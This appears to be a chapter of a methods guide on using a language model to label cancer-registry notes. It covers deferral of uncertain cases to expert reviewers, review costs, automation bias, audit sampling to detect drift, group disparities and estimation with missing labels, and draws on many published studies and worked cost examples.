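Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, studied photographs from automatic cameras in the Serengeti, where the task is to say whether a picture contains an animal. The model was right on 97.8% of the images it kept and 57.7% of the 1% it deferred. Individual volunteers had been right about 96% of the time on a broader set, but 198 people recruited online were right on only 58.4% of deferred images, where guessing would give 50%. Part of that drop came from the recruits being new to the task and from the researchers choosing images so that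 the model was wrong on half of them. But participants who had not seen the model's answers also did worse on the images it had mislabelled, getting 50.5% of them right, compared with 66.3% of those it had labelled correctly.

### The review load

At 70% coverage, the model leaves 3,000 of the registry's 10,000 notes for review, which costs $36,000 at $12 per note. If $12 pays for 12 minutes of a registrar's time, the reviews take 600 hours.

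That 12 minutes is an average over all notes. If declined notes take twice that long, the 3,000 reviews take 1,200 hours and cost $72,000. Coding all 10,000 notes by hand would take 2,000 hours, so accepting 70% of the model's labels saves only 40% of the work, because the accepted notes are the quicker ones to code.

The longer reviews can also create a queue. Suppose 500 notes arrive each week for 20 weeks, and the model declines 150 of each week's notes. A registrar who works 40 hours a week can review 200 notes at 12 minutes each, but only 100 at 24 minutes. The queue then grows by 50 notes a week and reaches 1,000 after 20 weeks, which would take another ten weeks to clear. The registry can hire someone, leave some fields empty or accept more of the model's labels. Accepting more labels may be right even without a queue, because a $24 review lowers the threshold in the cost rule from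 0.91 to 0.85.

These figures cover one variable. If the model declines 30% of notes on each of five variables, and the declines are unrelated, 83% of the notes need at least one review. The registry should send a registrar all the declined variables for a note at once, so that nobody has to read the note twice.

Published time savings often ignore the difference in difficulty between declined cases and the rest. In *A Case Study of Scalable Content Annotation*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) had three models classify code files and sent people the files on which the models disagreed or lacked confidence. The share sent for review ranged from zero, for a yes/no question about the programming language, to 67%, for a task that could require inventing a new category. The reported time savings of 32% to 100% are roughly the shares of files that nobody reviewed, so they are accurate only if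 a file sent for review takes no longer than an average one.

Bondi and colleagues estimated that deferral would cut a month's work on the Serengeti images from 302 hours to 3. They allowed ten seconds for every image in the 302 hours, although the same estimate assumes that an easy image takes one second. If easy images take one second, labelling everything by hand would take about 33 hours. Deferral would then save about 30 hours instead of 299, which is still about 90% of the time.

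### Showing experts the model's label

Bondi and colleagues also tested what to tell reviewers. Each participant labelled 80 deferred images, 20 in each of four conditions: no message, a message that the model had deferred, the model's label, and both the message and the label. Accuracy was 61.9% when participants were told only that the model had deferred, compared with 58.4% with no message. Bondi and colleagues suggest that people probably concentrated more because they expected a hard image.

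Seeing the model's label made people more likely to choose it. When the label was wrong and appeared without a deferral message, accuracy was 41.9%, 8.7 percentage points lower than with no message. When the label was right, accuracy rose by only 5.1 points, because people already agreed with the model on many of the images it had labelled correctly, which left fewer answers to correct.

On these figures, showing the label helps only if more than 63% of the labels shown are right. The Serengeti model fell short of that on its deferred images. The registry's model might reach it, because a threshold of 0.91 declines many labels that are probably correct. If 80% of the declined labels were right, showing them would raise accuracy by about 2.3 points. Trained registrars may react differently from amateurs looking at photographs, so the registry should hide the label on a random half of its first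 few hundred reviews and compare the results.

A notice that the model has declined can also cause errors. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, asked 259 clinicians to treat patients with acute respiratory failure. The condition has three common causes, which can occur together and need different treatments. Each clinician judged three cases without a model and then six with one. One group, chosen at random, saw all the model's predictions. For the other group, the system replaced harmful predictions with a notice that the model deferred to the clinician.

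The table covers only the decisions for which the system judged the prediction harmful.

| What clinicians saw | Accuracy | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| The model's prediction, usually wrong | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| A notice that the model deferred | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Hiding the model's wrong predictions eliminated the increase in unneeded treatments but not the increase in missed treatments. Clinicians may have taken a missing prediction as a sign that the patient did not have the disease, even though they had confirmed beforehand that it was not one. Missed treatments rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used such a tool and by 2 points among those who had, but the study was too small to test that difference.

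The experiment made deferral look better than it would be in practice, because the system used the patients' known diagnoses to identify wrong predictions. Every clinician also first assessed the cases without the model, so the order may explain part of the change.

The result matters for a registry because each note has many variables. A registrar who sees four completed fields and a blank for perineural invasion may be inclined to enter "absent", which is the $500 error in the earlier example. The form should have no default answer, and registrars' training should include notes where the model declined and the finding was present.

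### Assisted coding and machine-only coding

In *Large Language Models Are Effective Human Annotation Assistants* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026), experts from the Global Terrorism Database coded nine variables for 212 sets of news documents, with and without a model's suggestions. They took 25% less time with the suggestions and adopted about 60% of them. The adoption rate ranged from 92% for the country of an attack to 40% for its location. Gu and colleagues attribute this difference to a precise definition of "country" and a vague one of "location". The difference is mildly reassuring, because experts who approved every suggestion would have adopted both kinds equally often.

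Experts also agreed with one another more when they saw the model's suggestions. This could mean that their labels were more accurate, or that they had accepted the same wrong suggestions. A registry would need reference labels from experts who had not seen the model's output to tell which.

The models did worse on their own. When the documents did not contain a value, most of the models tested recognised this only about a quarter of the time and otherwise supplied one. They also struggled with an earlier step, grouping documents by event, in which the best method reproduced 203 of the experts' 371 groups. The models were small or are now old, but an invented value is the kind of error a hurried reviewer would approve.

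### Showing a shortlist or the evidence

A prediction set is a list of labels built to contain the correct label at a chosen rate, such as 95% of the time. The registry could give the expert this list instead of a single label. Bary, Macq and Petit (2025), in *No Need for Learning to Defer?*, review earlier research in which experts were more accurate when they had to choose from such a list than when they could overrule it.

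A compulsory list is risky for declined notes because the 95% applies to all notes together. Suppose the registry accepts the model's label on the 7,000 notes whose list has one entry, and 2% of those labels are wrong. Those 140 notes are among the 500 whose list omits the right label. The other 360 are among the 3,000 notes sent for review, so a compulsory list would force an error on 12% of the reviewed notes. A "none of these" option avoids these forced errors but may lose some of the benefit of a compulsory choice.

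Another option is to show experts the model's reasons. Banerjee, Teso and Passerini (2023) argue in *Learning to Guide Human Experts via Personalized Large Language Models* that ordinary deferral leaves experts without help on the hardest cases, while a suggested label makes them rely too much on the machine. They propose written guidance that leaves the decision to the expert, but their results are preliminary.

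Strong, Men and Noble (2024), in *Trustworthy and Practical AI for Healthcare*, tested a model's guidance on reports of spinal MRI scans. For each diagnosis, the model gave a probability and its best reasons for and against. Twenty biomedical researchers who were not spine specialists judged the 30 labels on which the model was least certain. Those who disagreed with the model then saw its guidance and could change their answer. All 20 became more accurate, and whether they changed their minds depended on whether the model was right.

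That is encouraging, but participants who agreed with a wrong label never saw the reasons against it. Strong and colleagues also did not include a group that was told of the disagreement but not shown the reasons, so just knowing about the disagreement may have prompted people to reread the report.

The registry could adopt the same order. The registrar reads the note and enters a label, then sees the model's label and quoted evidence and may revise the answer. If the software stores both answers, the registry can count how often the model corrected a mistake and how often it caused one. This takes longer than approving a suggestion, so a registry with a long queue might do it only for the variables where errors do the most harm.

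### Learning to defer

The cost rule for imperfect experts compares the expert's chance of being right, a, with the model's, p. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, train a system to make that comparison for each case. If reviews are free, the system should defer to the expert when a is at least p.

Their method trains one network both to label cases and to decide which ones to defer. The network has an output for each label and another for "defer", and it converts them into shares s that add up to 1. For a training case with true label y, the quantity to minimise is

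$$-\log s_y \;-\; \mathbf{1}\{\text{the expert was right}\}\,\log s_{\text{defer}}.$$

The first term rewards the network for giving a large share to the true label, and the second for giving a large share to "defer", but only where the expert was right. With enough data and a flexible enough network, the best label's share approaches p/(1 + a) and the share for "defer" approaches a/(1 + a). If p is 0.70 and a is 0.80, the shares are 0.39 and 0.44, so the system defers. If a is 0.60 instead, they are 0.44 and 0.38, so the system uses the model's label.

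Training both parts together also lets a small model concentrate on the cases that experts get wrong. On a set of small photographs, with an expert simulated from real people's answers, joint training reached 96.3% accuracy. Training separate models of the classifier's and the expert's confidence and comparing them reached 95.1%. In one test on tweets labelled for hate speech, joint training reached 92.9%, compared with 92.4% for the separate models.

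The gain on photographs required far more human work. The joint method deferred 48% of the images, compared with 21% for the simpler one, which amounts to about 23 extra reviews for each error avoided. At $12 a review, avoiding a $200 error costs about $280. Mozannar and Sontag's general method allows for a review fee, and a registry would need to include that fee.

Adding an expert can make a system less fair, as happened with the tweets. The classifier alone wrongly flagged tweets in African-American English at a rate 22.6 percentage points higher than other tweets. When the simpler method combined it with a simulated expert with almost no such bias, the gap rose to 44.9 points. A registry should therefore compare error rates between patient groups in the finished table, after review.

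Most tests of learning to defer simulate the experts. In *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data*, Sun, Strong and Noble (2026) used real radiologists' readings of 324 chest X-rays, made with and without a model's help. The model alone was right 92.0% of the time, the radiologists alone 91.9%, and the radiologists with help 92.3%. Ordinary learning to defer also reached 92.0%. When the system could also choose whether the radiologist saw the model's output, accuracy rose to 97.5%, with 38% of decisions deferred.

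A version given only the finding in question, such as a fracture or an enlarged heart, did equally well. This version is effectively a table that lists, for each of 14 findings, who should decide and whether to show the model's output. The gain is surprisingly large for such a simple rule, but the evidence is limited because Sun and colleagues pooled the radiologists into one average reader and had to simulate the assisted readings in two larger data sets. Even so, a registry could build such a table for its own variables from a few hundred reviews, without training a network.

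### Choosing among experts

With several registrars, the registry also has to decide who gets each note. The training-free method of Bary and colleagues uses the prediction set for this. If the set contains one label, the system accepts it. If it contains several, the system measures each expert's accuracy on past cases where both the true label and the expert's answer are in the set, and picks the most accurate expert.

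Suppose the set for a note contains only "ductal" and "lobular". One registrar is right on 95% of all notes but on only 40 of 50 past notes involving just those two labels. A second is right on 90% of all notes and on 47 of those 50. The note goes to the second registrar.

On the small photographs, accuracy was 99.2% to 99.5%, on average within about 0.3 points of the best trained system. The method deferred 49% to 64% of the images, while the trained systems deferred essentially all of them, and it needed 1,500 labels from each expert instead of 50,000. On images of skin lesions, it beat every trained system with two of the three image models, using 840 labels per expert instead of 8,000. However, the skin experts were synthetic, with accuracies from 14% to 80%. Choosing well among such unequal experts is easier and more valuable than choosing among trained registrars.

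Even 840 labels from each of four registrars would cost the registry $40,320, more than the $36,000 for reviewing all 3,000 declined notes. The registry could start with the notes its registrars have already coded and route by specialty until it has more data. The method also assumes that an expert is equally good at all notes with the same candidate labels. It sets no limit on how many notes one person receives, so the best registrar could end up with most of the queue.

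### Fixed review budgets

Some organisations can pay for only a fixed number of reviews. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Confidence-based Check Set Selection*, dela Cruz, Hendrickx and Larson (2025) studied this with tweets about disasters, where a manager has time to check only a short list. They compared asking a model for its confidence in each tweet separately with giving it a batch and asking which tweets to check. Separate scores were more reliable. With batches, the models gave inconsistent answers and sometimes returned a list of the wrong length. The approach still did better than checking tweets at random.

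Tavakoli and Zamani (2025), in *Reliable Annotations with Less Effort*, combined four models to rate the clarifying questions that search engines show users. Their system accepted the majority label if the models' average confidence was high and their confidence scores were close together, and sent the rest for review. It cut human effort by 45% on one task and by 24% to 30% on four others, with a weighted kappa of at least 0.75 against the reference labels.

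Those savings look much less useful when the accepted labels are considered alone. The study simulated review by pasting in the reference labels, so every reviewed case matched the reference. On the task with the 45% saving, the finished table contained 239 labels that differed from the reference, which must all have been among the roughly 465 that the system accepted without review. About half the accepted labels were therefore wrong, and the share was at least as high on the other four tasks. Most of the errors on the first task were only one step off on a five-point scale, but the high overall agreement came mainly from the pasted labels.

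One weakness is that the system measured disagreement by the spread of the confidence scores, so a case could still pass when models assigned it different labels with high confidence. A registry should compare the labels themselves.

Confident errors are hard to find with any ranking based on the model's outputs. In *Confidently Wrong* (2026), a study of financial questions, reviewers could check 20% of the answers. Output-based rankings caught 7% to 25% of the confident errors, about what random checking would catch. Probes of the models' internal activations caught 26% to 40%. Both methods would miss most confident errors, which is one reason to audit accepted labels at random.

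*Risk Is Not Review Value* favours giving priority to errors that reviewers can fix. It tested this idea on 720 constructed answers, half of them wrong, with enough budget to review 144. Ranking by risk of error alone and ranking by a mix of risk, severity and ease of repair both left about 60% of the wrong answers unreviewed, close to the minimum possible with that budget. But the mixed ranking selected about 102 errors that the available evidence could correct, compared with about 43 for risk alone, so it left 72% of errors uncorrected rather than 88%. No human reviewers took part, and fixed rules decided which errors were repairable.

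### Signs of a failing handover

A registry can spot most problems from data that its review software already collects, provided it knows what to expect from declined notes.

- **Experts approve nearly everything.** Suppose the model was right on 75% of declined notes in the threshold-setting sample. Out of 200 reviews, registrars should approve about 150 labels, and chance alone would rarely push that above 162. If they approve 190, the registry should hide the label on the next 50 notes and see whether the registrars still reach the same answers as the model.
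- **Declined cases come back blank.** Some blanks are correct because the note lacks the answer. A second registrar should read about 30 of them. If that person can label many of the notes, the first reviewers are giving up too early. If not, the registry needs other documents. A sudden rise in "absent" deserves the same check.
- **Review time shrinks as the queue grows.** Registrars do get faster with practice, so a fall from 24 minutes to 12 is not proof of carelessness. The registry should have someone recode 50 notes from before the queue built up and 50 from after. If accuracy has fallen, it should add staff or reduce the number of notes it sends for review, because pressing the registrars to clear the queue would make the problem worse.

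## Checking the error rate after the system goes live

When experts review only the notes that the model declines, they don't see errors in the labels that the registry accepts. Suppose a hospital starts pasting old diagnoses at the top of its reports, and the model mistakes them for current ones. The model is confident in these labels, so the registry accepts them without expert review. The error rate that the registry measured when it set the threshold doesn't account for these mistakes, because it was based on notes from before the change.

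*When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) uses a simulation to show how easily such a change can go unnoticed. In the simulation, software teams release some updates based on offline test scores and test the others on live users first. When the link between scores and real outcomes changed only among the updates released directly, monitoring the live trials detected the change in 1.7% of runs.

To remedy this, the registry draws a random audit sample of accepted notes, regardless of the model's confidence, and experts code them without seeing the model's labels. Auditing only the least confident accepted labels would probably find more errors per review, but it would miss the pasted diagnoses and would not measure the error rate among all accepted labels.

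An audit can sample doubtful labels more often and still estimate the overall error rate, if every accepted note has a known, nonzero chance of selection. Suppose the registry audits 20% of 1,000 doubtful accepted notes and 6% of the 2,500 others, and finds 12 errors in the first group and three in the second. Dividing each group's errors by its chance of selection gives an estimate of 12/0.20 + 3/0.06 = 110 errors among the 3,500 notes, or 3.1%. The unweighted rate, 15 errors in 350 audits, would be 4.3%.

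Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing*, used this kind of weighting to estimate average human labels. On a set of people's preferences between chatbots, their method needed about 870 human labels to reach a given precision, compared with about 1,100 for the best alternative. But it assumes that the cases come from a fixed distribution, which a registry cannot take for granted after launch. A simple random sample is also better for spotting change, because the weighting counts a single error in the rarely audited group as almost 17, which would make short-term estimates fluctuate sharply.

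### How many audits it takes

Suppose 500 notes arrive each week and the registry accepts the model's label on 350 of them. It audits 10% of those, or 35 notes a week, for $420. The error rate was 2% at launch, and the registry wants to know whether it rises to 5%. The table shows how well different numbers of audits would detect that increase.

| Notes audited | Errors that trigger an alarm | Chance of a false alarm at 2% | Chance of an alarm at 5% | Weeks needed |
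|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 5.1% | 56% | 3 |
| 200 | 8 | 4.9% | 79% | 6 |
| 300 | 11 | 4.1% | 89% | 9 |
| 500 | 16 | 4.7% | 98% | 14 |

With 200 audits, the registry needs almost six weeks to notice the rise and has a one in five chance of missing it. It accepts 2,000 labels in that time. About 100 of them are wrong instead of 40, and the 60 extra errors cost $12,000. Auditing 20% of accepted notes would halve the delay and save about $6,000 each time the error rate rose this much. It would cost another $21,840 a year, so it pays for itself only if such a rise happens about four times a year, not counting the errors that auditors correct.

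After an alarm, rechecking all 2,000 labels would cost the registry $24,000, which is more than the $20,000 cost of the 100 errors among them. The registry would do better to recheck the labels closest to the threshold, unless the audits show that the errors come from one hospital or one kind of report.

A second expert should settle each disagreement between the auditor and the model, as with the threshold-setting sample. For 200 audits, this adds about ten reviews, or $120. Without the second review, auditors who are wrong on 3% of notes would usually set off a false alarm.

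### Repeated checks

A registry that tests every block of 200 audits runs about nine tests a year. Each test has a 4.9% chance of a false alarm, so the chance of at least one in a year is 37%. Raising the limit from eight errors to ten cuts that to about 7%, but each test then detects a rise in the error rate to 5% only 55% of the time. It is better to audit another 200 recent notes immediately after a first alarm, because the chance of two false alarms in a row is only about one in 400.

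Checking more often makes false alarms more likely. *Who Drifted* (2026) criticises the common practice of running a 5% significance test on a rolling window after every new observation, because this does not control false alarms. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026) warns that guarantees for a fixed sample may not hold if the decision to stop sampling depends on the results.

Alternatively, the registry can keep a running score and check it after every audit. The score starts at 1. Each error multiplies it by 0.05/0.02 = 2.5, and each correct label multiplies it by 0.95/0.98 = 0.97. If the true error rate stays at 2%, the score has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, however often the registry checks it. If the rate is 5% from the start, the score takes about 200 audits on average to reach 20.

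Correct labels lower the score, which delays detection if the error rate rises later. After 200 audits at a 2% error rate, the score would typically be about 0.09, and detecting a rise would take roughly 150 extra audits. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* addresses this by combining many scores that start at different times, while still limiting false alarms over the system's lifetime.

### CARED, a method that adjusts as the data change

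An alarm tells the registry that its threshold has stopped working. Zhang, Huang and Jin (2026), in *Conformal Annotation with Randomized Expert Review*, instead use each round of audits to adjust the acceptance rule for the next one. They built the method, CARED, for pathologists who label cells on microscope slides. The model is an image classifier, but the procedure works for any fixed list of labels:

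1. A batch of about 500 cells arrives, and the model gives each cell a score for every cell type.
2. For each type, the system looks at recently audited cells of that type and finds a cutoff score. At a level of 0.10, about 10% of those cells scored below the cutoff.
3. Each new cell gets a prediction set containing every type whose score reaches its cutoff.
4. The system draws 10% of the batch at random, and experts label those cells.
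5. For the other cells, the system accepts the label if the set contains only one. If the set is empty, it accepts the type with the highest score. If the set contains several labels, an expert later chooses from them.
6. The system updates the level for each type before the next batch arrives.

The update depends on misses, meaning audited cells whose prediction set left out the true type. If α is the target and γ a small step size, the new level for a type is

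$$\text{new level} = \text{old level} + \gamma\,(\alpha \times \text{audited cells of that type} - \text{misses}).$$

Suppose the target is 10%, γ is 0.005 and experts find 20 ductal cells in the audit, three of which are misses. The target allows two, so the level drops from 0.100 to 0.095. The cutoff for "ductal" also drops, so more sets include that label and the system accepts fewer cells automatically. With only one miss, the level would have risen to 0.105.

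This works without stable data because the level reflects the running total of past misses. If it has fallen from 0.100 to 0.060, there have been (0.100 − 0.060)/0.005 = 8 more misses than the target allowed, however the slides changed in the meantime. The level cannot fall much below zero, because every set then includes the correct type, which rules out further misses. The excess therefore stays limited as the number of audited cells grows, so the miss rate among audited cells approaches 10%. Because the audit is random, the rate among the other cells does too. Every wrong automatic label involves a miss, so the share of cells with wrong automatic labels ends up at or below 10%.

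The method still requires that each cell type keep appearing and that the system finalize its scores before it selects the audit sample. The earlier one-time guarantees, by contrast, apply only while new cases resemble the sample used to set the threshold.

### What CARED achieved on tissue slides

Zhang, Huang and Jin tested CARED on slides of pancreas, lung and ovary tissue, each with 61,490 to 150,748 cells. They took the true cell types from gene-expression measurements, which do not depend on how the cells look. With a 10% error target and a 10% audit, wrong automatic labels stayed below 10% of cells in the long run on all three slides. On the lung slide, up to 70% of cells went without review.

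For comparison, they also set the cutoffs once, using ten randomly chosen regions of the pancreas slide, and repeated this 200 times. The final miss rates varied widely around 10%, while CARED's stayed close to it. CARED still approached its target when experts audited only 1% of cells, but more slowly. In a smaller test, the cells came in the order a real annotator had labelled them. The error rate stayed near the target even though experts audited only about four cells per round.

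The 70% figure is an average over cell types. More than 80% of malignant cells on the lung slide skipped review, but almost none of the pancreas slide's hormone-producing endocrine cells did. The model was less reliable on those, and they made up only 2% of the cells. A registry would probably see the same pattern, with review falling a lot for common labels and only a little for rare ones.

CARED's 10% limit, like the limit in PAC Labels, does not apply to the accepted labels alone. Up to 13% of the accepted labels could be wrong if 70% of cells skip review, and up to 45% could be wrong if only 20% do. Zhang, Huang and Jin list controlling the error rate among accepted labels as future work, so a registry that used CARED would still have to measure selective risk from its audits.

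A long-run average is also a poor guide to the error rate in a single batch. For example, if eighteen batches have 5% errors and two have 55%, the average is 10%. The system can react to a sudden change only after experts have audited some of the affected cases. CARED's theory limits the batches' total deviation from the target, but that limit grows as long as new batches keep differing from recent ones. A researcher who uses registry data from only one month or one hospital therefore cannot rely on the average. A week's audits would not be enough either, because finding no errors in 35 notes shows only that the error rate is below 8.2%.

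*Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2026) offers another method that needs no assumptions about the data. Experts review every case below a confidence threshold and spot-check the others at a fixed rate. The method controls the share of the model's errors that escape review. With a 20% target and 10% spot checks, an error found in a spot check raises the threshold 35 times as much as an error found in ordinary review lowers it.

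That target suits a security team that wants to catch most attacks, but it is riskier for a registry. If the model made 1,000 errors, the system would miss about 200. If the model got worse and made 2,000, the system would miss about 400 and still meet its target.

### Unequal errors between groups

Audits can also reveal differences that an overall error rate hides. Suppose hospital A uses a standard report template, and hospital B pastes old diagnoses into its reports. The registry applies the same threshold to both.

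| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Notes | 8,000 | 2,000 |
| Errors if the model labels every note | 640 (8%) | 400 (20%) |
| Labels accepted | 7,000 (87.5%) | 1,000 (50%) |
| Errors among accepted labels | 140 (2%) | 200 (20%) |

Overall, 4.25% of accepted labels are wrong, which meets a 5% limit. But abstention has widened the gap between the hospitals' error rates from 12 percentage points to 18. At hospital A, the model's confidence is usually low when its label is wrong, so the threshold removes most errors. At hospital B, high-confidence labels are wrong as often as low-confidence ones, so abstaining on half the notes does not lower the error rate.

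Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, found this pattern in five image and text datasets. In one, a model judged whether one sentence followed from another. As coverage fell from 100% to 50%, accuracy rose from 65% to 75% for the group with the lowest accuracy, but from 77% to 95% for the next lowest. In another, a model identified hair colour in photographs of celebrities, and abstaining more often lowered accuracy in the worst group.

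The cause was usually a misleading shortcut. In chest X-rays, for example, a model can learn to recognise fluid around the lungs by the tube that doctors insert to drain it. It then does badly on patients with fluid but no tube, who may still be waiting for treatment. Jones and colleagues also compared each threshold with a hypothetical rule that accepted the same numbers of right and wrong labels but chose them without regard to group. The real thresholds were substantially worse for the weakest group.

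These models were small and are now old, so the size of the gaps may differ in current language models. The same thing can happen with any model whose confidence is less informative for one group.

Coverage can differ between groups too. Models tend to be less certain about under-represented groups (*Unequal Uncertainty*, 2025), so those patients' notes are more likely to wait in the review queue or end up with empty fields. The size of the gap also depends on the confidence score. In *The Margin Knows the Background*, Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026) compared two scores on photographs of birds at 80% coverage. The coverage gap between groups was 2.5 to 5.5 times as large with one score as with the other, although the score with the smaller gap led to more errors overall. A registry should report both coverage and selective risk for each hospital and patient group.

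### Separate thresholds and what they cost

Setting a separate threshold for each group would not help hospital B if the model's errors there were spread evenly over all levels of confidence, because raising the threshold would not lower the error rate. Sending all 1,000 accepted notes to experts would cost $12,000. If experts are wrong 3% of the time, this would remove about 170 of the 200 errors, which would otherwise cost $34,000. Fixing the prompt so that the model ignores pasted diagnoses would cost less than expert review. Jones and colleagues' results support improving the model first. When they trained models to be about equally accurate on every group before any abstention, abstaining improved accuracy for all groups.

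Separate thresholds work better when confidence is informative within each group but the same score corresponds to different error rates in different groups. Their main drawback is that they need more labelled data. Each 5% limit requires 208 accepted notes, so ten hospitals would need 2,080, which would cost almost $25,000. Monitoring is harder too. If 35 audits a week were split evenly between ten hospitals, it would take more than a year to reach 200 for each. The registry could audit more notes from the hospitals it is worried about and weight the results when calculating the overall error rate.

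*Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (Salem, Pontes and colleagues, 2026) proposes a compromise for small groups. The method arranges groups in a tree, such as all notes, then hospitals, then report types within each hospital. It first applies the threshold for a case's most specific group. If that group has too little data, or the case doesn't meet the threshold, the method tries the next larger group. It sets each larger group's threshold using only the cases still unanswered after the smaller groups' thresholds were applied, and tests all the thresholds strictly enough for the error limits to hold at the same time.

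Salem and colleagues tested small language models on school science questions, with a 10% error limit. They set a single threshold on an equal mix of easy, medium and hard questions, then made half the test questions hard. The error rate exceeded the limit in 47% of trials with Qwen3-4B and 32% with Llama-3.1-8B. Simple separate thresholds for each level of difficulty reduced both figures to zero. Questions counted as "hard" when the model itself was unsure, so the failure was partly a result of how difficulty was defined. But when difficulty was based on another model's confidence, the single threshold still failed in 31% to 39% of trials.

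With the original mix of questions, the hierarchical method reduced coverage from 85% to 48% for Qwen and from 70% to 48% for Llama, while failures fell from about 10% of trials to none in 500. Most of that gain in safety came from answering fewer questions. When Salem and colleagues tightened a single threshold to give the same coverage, it protected the worst group about as well in almost every test. The hierarchical method is still useful because it finds a safe level of coverage automatically. A registry with few labels per hospital could start with one stricter threshold and add separate ones only where audits show a problem.

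### Retesting after a change

The registry will know about some changes in advance, so it can retest the system before they take effect instead of waiting for an alarm. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) distinguishes data drift, in which the inputs change, from concept drift, in which the right answer for a given input changes. Adding a hospital usually causes data drift, and revising the codebook usually causes concept drift. A new model or prompt changes neither the inputs nor the right answers, but it can change the labels the system assigns and what its confidence scores mean.

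When the model version changes, the registry should run the new version on its whole threshold-setting sample and choose a new threshold. The experts' labels are still valid, so this costs only model fees. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) examined five version updates in models that scored essays. None of the new versions passed a test for equivalence with the version before it, and agreement with human scores clearly changed in four of the five updates. Agreement rose from Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 and fell from 4.5 to 4.6. Retesting only a few suspicious notes would be risky, because *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) found no signal that generally predicts which items a new version will get wrong. If the registry uses the same sample to choose between several versions, it should also check the chosen version on new notes.

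Camuffo and colleagues recommend keeping a fixed set of about 100 items and rerunning it after any change to the model or its settings. They accept a change in kappa of less than 0.05, investigate one between 0.05 and 0.10, and stop at 0.10 or more. But with two equally common labels, a change of 0.05 is a difference of only two or three items in 100, which could easily be chance. The set also deliberately includes borderline cases, so it cannot give an error rate. It is more useful as a quick check to decide when to run the full retest, and running it monthly helps catch updates that arrive without notice.

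*Who Drifted* points out that a fixed set also helps to explain an alarm, because changes in incoming cases cannot affect it. If the model's results on the fixed set get worse, the model has changed. If they stay the same while the audit error rate rises, the notes have probably changed.

The registry should treat every new prompt like a new model version, because the effect of a change is hard to guess from the wording. Murin (2026), in *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction*, ran differently worded prompts on hospital discharge summaries. Rewording changed the extracted main reason for admission on about one note in eight, while switching to a larger model from the same company changed it on almost half. In Salem and colleagues' tests, a more formal wording made little difference to the error rate, but asking the model to reason step by step raised it to 20%, twice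 the limit. Setting a new threshold brought the rate down to 7% but cut coverage from 67% to 36%.

After the codebook is revised, the experts' old labels may be wrong, so running the model on the stored sample would measure agreement with the old rules. If the revision affects only two labels, experts should recode every sample note that they or the model gave either label, plus about 30 others. If more than one of those 30 gets a new label, they should recode the whole sample. For a sample of 300 notes with 60 affected, recoding 90 notes costs $1,080, compared with $3,600 for all 300. The registry then chooses a new threshold and records which version of the codebook each label follows.

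Pathology reports at a new hospital may differ from those a system was tested on, because their structure, wording and format vary widely between institutions, according to *Automated Extraction of Cancer Registry Data from Pathology Reports*. In *Design and evaluation of an automated pediatric acute lymphoblastic leukemia registry*, a system without a language model automatically extracted 89.7% of the required variables at one hospital and 75.0% at another. Salem and colleagues moved Llama to a different set of questions to measure how many labels a new setting needs. With 25 labelled examples from the new set, no threshold passed. Coverage was 28% with 50 examples, 56% with 100 and 70% with 500.

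The registry should have experts code the new hospital's first 300 notes while the model labels them in the background. At 70% coverage, about 210 of the model's labels would meet the existing threshold. If no more than five of those are wrong, the registry can start accepting the model's labels that meet the threshold for that hospital's notes. The test costs $3,600. A hospital that sends five notes a week would take more than a year to supply 300, and reviewing all its notes by hand costs only $60 a week, so automation may not be worthwhile there.

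## Analysing data in which some labels are missing

Researchers mostly use a registry's records to calculate rates, compare hospitals and estimate what affects survival. Empty fields can distort all of these results, because the notes a model leaves unlabelled usually differ from the notes it labels.

### Why dropping the blanks gives the wrong answer

Suppose a researcher wants to know how many of the registry's 10,000 patients had cancer in their lymph nodes. The model labels 7,000 notes and abstains on the other 3,000. Assume for now that every accepted label is correct.

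| | Notes | Positive | Share positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 7,000 | 700 | 10% |
| Declined | 3,000 | 1,290 | 43% |
| All | 10,000 | 1,990 | 20% |

If the researcher drops the blanks, the rate comes out at 10%, half the true figure. This pattern is plausible because a pathologist who finds no cancer in the nodes often writes one standard phrase, while a positive report may cover several nodes, some of them doubtful, from more than one operation.

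The error is the share of notes declined multiplied by the difference in positive rate between accepted and declined notes, or 0.30 × (10% − 43%), which is about −10 percentage points. Collecting more notes does not reduce it, and neither does filling each blank with the average of the accepted labels, which leaves the estimate at 10%. Dropping the blanks gives an unbiased estimate of the positive rate only if declined notes are positive as often as accepted ones.

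Excluding declined notes can also distort comparisons. Suppose 20% of all notes are positive at each of two hospitals, and 43% of declined notes are positive at both, but the model declines 10% of notes at the first and 40% at the second. Among the remaining notes, the positive rates would be 17% and 5%. The researcher would report a large difference between the hospitals that came entirely from how easy their notes were to read.

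### The range of possible answers

The researcher can work out how much the blanks could affect the rate without paying for any reviews. The rate would be 7% (700/10,000) if every blank were "no" and 37% (3,700/10,000) if every blank were "yes". As long as the accepted labels are correct, the true rate lies between these bounds.

The range is always as wide as the share of blanks, so 30% blanks give a range of 30 percentage points. A range of 7% to 37% is enough to reject a claim that half of patients have cancer in their nodes, but not to tell whether the rate has risen since last year. If two hospitals each have 30% blanks, the range for the difference in their rates is 60 points wide, which is nearly always too wide to be useful.

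### Reviewing a random sample of the declined notes

Experts can narrow the range cheaply by reviewing some of the declined notes. Suppose they review 300 of the 3,000, chosen at random, and find that 130 are positive, or 43.3%. The estimate for all patients is then

$$0.70 \times 10\% + 0.30 \times 43.3\% = 20.0\%.$$

The 95% margin of error is about 1.7 points. The 300 reviews cost $3,600, compared with $36,000 for all 3,000. The other 2,700 fields stay empty, but that does not matter for estimating the rate.

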